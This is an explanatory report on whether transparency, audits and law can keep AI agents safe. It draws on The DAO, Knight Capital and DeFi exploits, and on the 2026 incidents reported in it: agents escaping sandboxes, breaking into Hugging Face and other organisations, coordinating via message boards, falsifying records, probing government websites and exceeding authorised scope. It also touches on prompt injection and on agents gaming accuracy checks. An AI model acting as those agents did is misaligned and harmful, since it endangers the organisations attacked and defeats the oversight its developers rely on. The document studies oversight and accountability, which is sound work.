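Transparency helps people decide what limits to set on an agent. Suppose an agent's database account has 40 permissions and the log shows that it used six of them over three months. The company can investigate the other 34 and remove those the agent doesn't need. The log is only a starting point, because the agent may need some permissions only once a year and may have used others merely because it had them.

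Records can also reveal whether a barrier holds. Testers can attempt forbidden actions and check that the software refuses them, and a log of refused requests can reveal an agent that keeps probing the same limit. Records are most useful if they come from both sides of the barrier. A sandbox's own log may omit an action that bypassed it, so without outside evidence a company may keep relying on a barrier that has already failed. TechTarget notes that one of three intrusions by Anthropic's models went undetected for months.

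The strongest case for transparency here is a record that people can read before the agent acts. CaMeL's plan is a complete program, so a person or another program can inspect it in advance, which Foerster and colleagues count among the design's main advantages. In AgentDojo, a plan averaged 52 lines of code and about five tool calls, which a programmer could check in a few minutes. Plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, with many branches that would never run, so checking them would take much longer. This review can prevent harm only if the software waits for approval and cannot depart from the plan afterwards.

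Keeping records also creates a privacy risk. The log of an assistant that reads private mail may contain copies of the mail, giving intruders another place to find it. Jenkins and colleagues raise the same concern about a medical agent whose audit trail contains intimate details about patients. They suggest limiting who may read each part of the record and keeping routine data for less time than evidence that regulators need.

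### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

If barriers can fail, one response is to stop building agents that depend on them so heavily. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output |
| Router | Which of two or more set paths the program takes |
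| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risks to people grow as users give up more control. It divides agents into five levels of autonomy. At the first four, developers decide what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the fifth, full autonomy, the agent can create a security breach that nobody foresaw. The paper finds many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and recommends "semi-autonomous" agents over which people keep some control. As a warning, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People averted a disaster by checking other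 warning systems.

The paper also describes opposing views. Some people hope that fully autonomous systems would help scientists understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

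Supporters of graded autonomy can accept that risk rises with autonomy and still oppose banning the highest level. They think developers should give an agent more freedom as evidence of its safety accumulates, and less where mistakes would be serious or irreversible. Huang describes a framework of this kind by Engin and Hand, which tracks an agent's authority over time to detect whether it is approaching a dangerous threshold.

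The safety of an action space depends more on how much an agent's actions can affect, and whether people can undo them, than on whether the agent can write and run code. CaMeL's privileged model writes a new program for every request, but the interpreter restricts what the program can do. A multi-step agent that can't write any code could still empty a bank account if its payment tool had no limit.

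Mitchell and colleagues can answer that they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined as CaMeL is. The dispute then depends on whether the constraints hold, and the escapes of 2026 strengthen their case. An agent its developers believed was confined turned out to have far more freedom than they had granted it. Graded autonomy therefore requires developers to retest the constraints with each more capable model before giving that model its predecessor's permissions.

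## Can a system fail when every part is open to inspection?

The agents that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 ran on models that nobody fully understands, so an advocate of transparency could blame the escapes on what remained hidden. Conventional software is a fairer test, because people write it line by line and anyone who has the code can read it. An investment fund in 2016 and a stockbroker in 2012 both lost enormous sums through software that was much easier to inspect than any AI agent.

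### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. It used the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether. According to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), the fund held about $162 million in ether and had 23,000 voting members. Anyone could read its code and see every payment on the public ledger.

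The contract had a flaw that Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares to a cash machine that hands out money before deducting it from the account. In simplified form, the contract took three steps when a member withdrew money:

1. Look up the member's balance.
2. Send the money.
3. Set the balance to zero.

On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs as soon as the payment arrives. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting the same withdrawal again, before the contract reached step 3. An attacker with a balance of 100 ether would receive 3,000 ether from 30 such requests. If the contract had set the balance to zero before sending the money, the second request would have withdrawn nothing.

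Programmers had publicly discussed this kind of flaw, called reentrancy, before the attack. CoinDesk reported on June 14, 2016, that a member of the fund's online forum had confirmed that The DAO's code contained it. Slock.it, which wrote the software, published a fix a day later and announced that no funds were at risk. ForkLog reported that Slock.it's founder, Stephan Tual, credited the open development process with finding and resolving the problem so quickly. But the fix could take effect only if the members voted for it. On June 17, the attacker began to drain the fund and took roughly $60 million.

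The flaw discussed on the forum involved dividend payments, but the attacker reached it through the function for leaving the fund. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) notes that The DAO's creators had already corrected the same programming pattern in a planned update. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) reports that the designer of Solidity, the language The DAO was written in, had reviewed the code. Three weeks earlier, the same blog had called for a halt to the fund because of other faults in its design (*A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, 2016).

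The blog also questioned whether the theft was a hack. The DAO had no specification apart from its code, and the code permitted the withdrawals. An inspector with complete access to the program and its transactions could not determine what the program was supposed to do.

AI agents are harder to inspect than The DAO but usually easier to stop. The DAO's code consisted of explicit instructions, whereas a model's parameters are numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret, so readers are even more likely to miss a fault in a model. However, The DAO was unusually hard to repair because changing it meant asking 23,000 people to vote. A company can usually withdraw an agent's credentials in minutes, so a warning three days before an attack would be more useful to it. Publishing the code also helped the thief, who stood to gain a lot by finding a flaw that the reviewers had missed.

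### Losses from audited contracts

The DAO was an early experiment, and many later projects hired specialists to audit their contracts. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) examined 218 thefts and other exploits between January 2022 and March 2026. In 105 of them, the victim had received at least one public audit. These cases accounted for about $4.3 billion of the $7.76 billion lost.

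Less than half of this money was lost through code flaws that auditors had missed. The largest theft, of over $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, began with phishing. The people who had to authorise changes to a wallet approved a change that had been disguised. Auditors had examined the underlying contract but not the interface these people used to approve changes.

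*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) records 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and identifies public audits for 68 of them. In 46 of the 68, the attack went through something outside the scope of every audit, such as a signing key, a website script or a later version of the code. These 46 cases made up 94.4 percent of the losses, or 72.1 percent if the two largest are excluded. Another 20 attacks went through code or logic that auditors had been asked to examine, and there was not enough public evidence to classify the other two.

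These figures partly support the case for transparency, since most of the money was lost through parts of the system that no identified audit had covered. The 20 cases within scope are better evidence that people can examine a faulty part and still miss the fault, but they account for only $35 million of the losses. Neither study can measure how many thefts audits prevented, because neither includes audited projects that were never robbed. Beyer and two of the other three researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for security companies.

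The November 2025 theft from the trading platform Balancer, which exploited a rounding flaw, shows why finding a suspicious line of code may not be enough. In *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits says it reported the same type of flaw in a related part of the system in 2021, but gave it "undetermined severity" because it could not establish whether anyone could exploit it there. In 2022, the company reviewed the type of trading pool that attackers later robbed, but that review did not cover the library of calculations containing the flaw.

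A rounding error of one unit barely affects a pool of a million units, but it changes the value of a pool of ten units by 10 percent. The attackers combined transactions so that small errors added up to a profit. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that the attackers took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. To judge the flaw correctly in 2021, the auditors would have had to work out its effects under unusual conditions and in long sequences of trades, and they could not read those effects directly from the code.

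### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. Its staff could read and change the software that sent its orders to the market. On August 1, 2012, that software made more than four million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

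Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, and relied on a counter to stop it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counter without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code that reused the same switch, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, orders with the switch turned on activated Power Peg on that server, and it kept buying and selling because the counter no longer stopped it.

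Knight had information about the problem both before and after trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, one part of the system recorded that customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the part that was sending new ones. Senior staff also saw an enormous position growing in one of the firm's accounts, but could not quickly tell where it came from.

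Staff searched for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and increased the losses. They had full access to the code, but not enough time to understand how its parts were interacting.

The account's $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it held and the shares it owed. If these had grown at a steady rate, they would have exceeded the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point would not have required anyone to diagnose the fault.

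The SEC found that Knight could also have prevented the incident by having someone act on the emails or having a second technician check the servers. The case is therefore strong evidence that information is hard to use in time, but weaker evidence that complete information can't prevent failures. It is also a limited guide to AI agents, because Power Peg repeated one mechanical error, whereas an agent might notice that an order was complete and stop, or might find an unexpected way to continue.

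### Does having a program mean knowing what it will do?

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on what anyone can learn from a program's code. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

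If a checker could determine whether any given program would ever issue a command to erase a customer table, it could also determine whether any harmless program, *P*, eventually finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs *P* and then issues the command, because the new program issues the command only if *P* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

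The theorem does not prevent people from proving things about a particular program. For example, researchers have proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. Engineers can also restrict a design, for instance by using a language in which every loop has a fixed limit, or reject any program that their checker cannot verify. If a program can run for only a limited number of steps on a limited set of inputs, a checker can in principle try every case.

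Ethereum charges for each step of a program and limits how many steps a transaction may take, so Rice's theorem does not explain why people failed to stop the attack on The DAO. People had found The DAO's flaw. The theorem similarly has limited relevance to AI agents, because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and developers can cap the length of a run.

The practical difficulty is the number of cases to check. An agent with 20 tools can use them in about 10 trillion different sequences over ten steps (20¹⁰), not counting the different inputs to each tool. An overseer with a complete copy of the agent could still be unable to work through everything it might do.

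### Is published code enough for accountability?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an organisation accountable for automated decisions. The code alone may not reveal how a program will behave with real data, and outsiders may have no way to confirm that the published version is the one that ran.

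Suppose a government publishes the program that picks the winners of a visa lottery at random. Everyone can read the program and agree that it is fair. But an applicant who loses can't tell whether officials ran it once or kept running it until a friend of theirs won, because the program can pick different winners each time.

The paper proposes that the government commit to its program and secret random number before the lottery by publishing a code computed from them, similar to the codes in tamper-evident logs. Afterwards, it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed program and number produced the announced winners. Such a proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Applicants could check the result without seeing the program, which helps where publishing a rule would let people evade it, as with the selection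 of tax returns for audit.

A company could apply the same idea to an agent's payments by proving that each one complied with a fixed spending policy, without disclosing customers' details. The policy itself could still be badly specified.

### When every part works as specified

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems fail because of how their parts interact, rather than because one part breaks. He thought this was especially likely when the parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and the effects spread too quickly for anyone to intervene. Knight's order system met both conditions. Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable in the long run, and warned that adding safety devices can make a system more complex.

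Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software and aircraft safety, develops a related idea in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), where she treats safety as a property of the whole system that designers have to maintain by restricting how its parts interact. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors in its legs had probably produced a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, turning off the engines while the craft was still above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, and the software responded to them as its requirements specified, but nobody had made sure that the two would work safely together.

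Even if every part of a system meets its specification, the system is guaranteed to be safe only if those specifications together imply the safety condition. Inspecting the parts one at a time can confirm that each meets its specification without establishing that the specifications together guarantee safety.

Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow because she thinks designers can find such problems by analysing the system's interactions and then add restrictions to prevent them. Complete records of the interactions would help with this analysis, but designers would still need to add the restrictions.

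### Agents that share tools

Two agents can cause this kind of accident even if both follow sensible rules. Suppose one agent deletes old backups to save space, but only if the customer's live record still exists, and another deletes unwanted live records, but only if a backup exists.

| Time | Backup agent | Record agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Confirms that the live record exists | |
| 9:00:01 | | Confirms that the backup exists |
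| 9:00:02 | Deletes the backup | |
| 9:00:03 | | Deletes the live record |

The customer's data is now gone, although each agent's condition was true when the agent checked it. Either agent's trace would pass an audit on its own. Someone could work out what happened by comparing the two, but only after the loss. As in The DAO, a program acts on a fact that changes before the program finishes. A lock that lets only one agent at a time check and change a customer's data would prevent this fault.

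Testing the agents separately would not reveal the problem, and testing them together takes far more work. If two agents each take ten steps, those steps can occur in 184,756 orders. Evidence about separate components supports a claim about the whole system only if the components' interactions are limited, which is often untrue of agents. Mirto and colleagues call this the "decomposition mismatch." Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents may behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict by studying each agent alone. They add that responsibility becomes hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome.

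*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines such failures in seven popular systems in which several agents work together on tasks such as programming. Experts read traces of the systems' runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. Roughly a third of the recorded failures arose between agents, for example because one ignored another's contribution or withheld information. The rest involved the design of the system or inadequate checking of the results.

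In one of their examples, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent learned from the service's instructions that it needed a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor, and the login failed. As at Knight, one part of the system had information that another part needed. The full conversation let the researchers see this, but it did not prevent the failure.

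These were mostly failures to complete a task, so they do not measure how often interactions cause serious harm. The classification also depends on judgement, since a bad instruction may cause one agent to misunderstand another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent separately, and the few prompt injections that still succeeded are a clearer example of harm from interaction. Agents may also cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, as the Hugging Face attackers did through their message board.

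### Quick repairs and formal proofs

Openness did help after the attack on The DAO. Buterin (2016), a co-founder of Ethereum, explained the flaw the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* and identified where the stolen ether had gone. He could do this because the code and the transactions were public. On July 20, the Ethereum community changed the network's rules to reverse the theft.

The repair was possible partly because the contract held the money for a long time. The attacker had moved the ether into a new fund with the same code, where it had to stay for 27 days. According to Hacking Distributed, converting it back into ordinary ether would take another 34. The community acted in 33 days, well within the 61 available. Balancer's users had no comparable opportunity, despite the public ledger, because the attackers needed less than half an hour. Reversing The DAO's transactions also risked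 making people trust smart contracts less, as Hacking Distributed had warned, because it showed that a community could undo them.

Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule, can stop a fault before it does harm. A proof that a contract always updates a balance before it sends money would have ruled out The DAO's flaw. But many people do not use the method. The DAO had made the flaw famous years earlier, yet Beyer counts 14 reentrancy attacks between 2022 and March 2026, with losses of $256 million.

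The rule can also be too weak, which is the same problem as a badly specified invariant. According to Trail of Bits, many developers relied on the rule that "rounding must favor the protocol", but this rule misses some errors that build up over several operations. The firm recommends writing down more precise rules, testing them on many generated inputs, and using formal verification for further assurance.

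Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will follow a rule such as "never harm a customer", but engineers can prove that the software around it follows simpler rules. They could prove, for instance, that the lock in the backup example never lets two agents change the same customer's data at once. The proof would hold however the agents reasoned, as long as every change went through the lock.

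Trail of Bits recommends secondary controls against faults that nobody has thought to rule out. These include delays, emergency pauses and limits on how fast money can leave a system. A limit of $1 million an hour would have kept the loss from a 30-minute attack to $1 million, whichever flaw the attackers had found.

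## Do audits make developers fix what they find?

Most auditors of AI agents report what they find, and the developer decides what to do about it. In the same way, Trail of Bits can recommend a limit on withdrawals from a trading platform, but only the people who run the platform can install one.

### What an audit needs

The company whose agent removes duplicate customer records may have given the agent's account permission to erase the whole customer table. To discover this, an auditor needs access to the account's settings and enough competence to recognise the danger. If the company pays for the audit, the auditor must also be independent enough to report bad news. The audit needs a standard, such as least privilege, by which the permission counts as a fault. And somebody must have the power to make the company remove the permission, or to stop the agent until it does.

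Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examine the first of these conditions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also use the model's parameters and internal states to search for harmful inputs more efficiently, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. It argues that black-box tests give little guidance on how to correct a fault. For example, they may reveal that an agent sometimes discloses customers' details, but not whether the cause lies in its training, its instructions or a tool.

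In later audit experiments, tools that examine a model's internals had mixed results, but searching the training data helped Anthropic's automated auditor. That is a good reason to give auditors access to more than the finished model.

An audit's value depends as much on the standard it applies as on the auditor's access to the system. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that uses one AI system to manage traffic, electricity and policing. The system sends more patrols to areas with more recorded incidents, and the patrols then record more incidents there. An auditor who checks whether the system follows its design will find nothing wrong. Santoro concludes that audits come too late for such faults, and that officials should settle the trade-offs before they put the system into use.

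The prospect of an audit can also deter people from misconduct. A scientist who loosens an accuracy check to make a failed simulation look successful knows that a reviewer may find out. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an agent that does the same has no career to protect. Penalties fall on the organisation, so they affect the agent only if people respond by changing its training, permissions or instructions. DeBardeleben therefore wants organisations to build in controls before the agent acts, and to ensure that the process that proposes an action is never the only one to approve and audit it.

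### Seeing without the power to change

The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing*. The first is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If the public learns of misconduct and nothing happens to those responsible, disclosure may produce cynicism instead of reform. Another is that a system may have changed by the time anyone examines it. They recommend examining people, organisations and software together, since the code alone isn't enough to determine who could have acted differently.

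The argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how often disclosure fails. A defender of transparency can also reply that disclosure sometimes leads to new powers to act, as when legislators respond to a scandal by creating a regulator. Whether that has happened with AI agents depends on what the new laws let anyone do with an audit's findings.

### Records, reviews and repairs in law

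| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Record | Outside review | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 | Law, with these duties postponed | Yes | Not in these articles | Not in these articles, but people must be able to stop the system |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Yes, every year | Indirectly, through penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Proposed in 2025 | Some | Voluntary certification, and rules for auditors | Indirectly, through loss of certification |
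| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Promised, but not enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill under revision | Yes | Yes | The government could suspend a model |

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically (Article 12). They must be transparent enough, and come with enough instruction, for deployers to interpret and use their output properly (Article 13). They must also be designed so that people can oversee them, override their output and interrupt them (Article 14). Other articles cover repair. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and Article 79 lets national authorities order corrections.

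These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

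Much of the audit covers the developer's own safety framework, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. If a company fails the audit, the pressure to change comes from the state's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, as the Daily Herald reported while the bill awaited signature.

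As introduced, California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have given AI developers some protection in lawsuits if a private body certified them, so developers would have had a reason to satisfy their certifiers. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct.

The White House accord contains the most explicit commitment to fixing problems, but it is the least enforceable. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive their reports. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*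 (2026), the internal team and the committee must both ensure that "any issues" are "remediated". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

### A verifier that can call the government

Among these measures, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to meeting all five conditions for an effective audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026. It would require large developers to have an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

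According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of the risk.

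The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer had failed to make. This might lead some verifiers to recommend more changes than necessary, but it would discourage them from uncritically approving a paying client's safeguards.

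The bill's standard is harder to apply because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent verifiers could disagree widely about both. A catastrophic risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify for an emergency order unless the Secretary expected the agents to cause much more harm. The developer would probably have to report the attack anyway, because the bill requires developers to disclose loss of control.

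Whether Congress will pass any version of the bill is uncertain. As introduced, it would have overridden state laws such as the one in Illinois. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

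A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill would apparently not have covered that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "structured testing". The breach began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

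The size of a penalty affects whether a company will repair a fault or pay the penalty. Suppose a repair would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $90 million. A single $3 million penalty would be much cheaper. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $10 million per violation per day, which for one violation would reach $90 million after nine days.

### Six days at OpenAI

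OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate after the Hugging Face attack, though no law required it to, and the parties agreed on terms on July 29. The investigators got only some of what METR had recently said a full investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
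|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| An assessment of the planned fixes | None, because remediation was out of scope |

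OpenAI also defined the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. That period left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues initially had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a broader set. They still had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it an innocent description. The agent's summary did not make clear that this conduct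 was malicious and deceptive.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the attackers' raw reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

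Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They also note that OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data when asked, and they believe that the investigation set a valuable precedent.

Critics object that an investigation isn't independent if its subject chooses the dates, limits the questions and can redact the findings. Some think the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the agents' cooperation began. Others want the law to guarantee the kind of access and editorial freedom that plane crash investigators have.

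Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The investigators' findings about falsified records also differed from the company's, so its right to redact evidently did not suppress every disagreement. But the critics are right about the fixes, because although the investigators could explain much of what the agents had done, they had no mandate to find out whether OpenAI had made a repetition less likely. Even a voluntary review can have a broader remit. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it assessed whether the company's evidence was adequate and its redactions were justified.

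### Who may refuse a restart?

Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that outside investigators should be able to examine a company's decisions as well as its agents' behaviour. He is particularly concerned with OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations on July 7, after staff had repaired the package store. Researchers, security staff and the people running the store had each seen part of the problem, but nobody had put the parts together and asked whether the evaluation as a whole was still safe.

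Singh compares this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people at NASA had repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and that each decision to proceed made the next problem easier to accept. She called this the "normalization of deviance". In the same way, repairing one server can come to seem like enough reason to restart everything that depends on it.

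Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to review the findings of research and security staff before any restart. The team could demand changes beyond the repaired part, or withhold approval if the evidence did not show that the safeguards would keep agents within their limits. The company would also have to record its reasons for restarting.

OpenAI has not published its staff's reasoning, so it is uncertain whether they had grown used to the warnings. Singh's proposal would be useful either way, because a team required to write down why an evaluation was safe would have had to account for the message board that colleagues had identified on June 27. But a safety team works for the company whose plans it may have to block, so Singh also wants outside evaluators to have enough time to verify the evidence and protection against losing access when their conclusions are unwelcome.

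### Did disclosure cause the pauses of 2026?

Defenders of transparency can point out that developers changed course in 2026, although no auditor could order them to. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

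The public report by the METR and Redwood investigators can't have caused OpenAI's August pause, because it appeared eight days after the announcement. OpenAI had already received earlier versions privately, which may have had some influence. Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack in July is a more plausible cause. But the breach, its disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible all came within about ten days, so it is impossible to separate the effect of publicity from that of the harm itself.

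Associated Press linked the September pause to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer, but the Press Trust of India linked it to the escape on September 20, which OpenAI had detected itself. If the second account is right, the company was responding to its own monitoring, and publication came afterwards.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that information about a fault can prevent harm to the public. According to Reuters, internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. People inside the company saw the fault and had the power to withhold the model. Public disclosure of the fault did not cause that decision, though months of bad publicity may have made a risky release less attractive.

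Disclosure had a clearer effect on what companies promised. Singh reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to employees', and that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification. Neither pledge gave an evaluator the authority to stop a training run. OpenAI itself decided when to end its August pause. About three weeks after it restarted its largest run, another agent escaped its sandbox.
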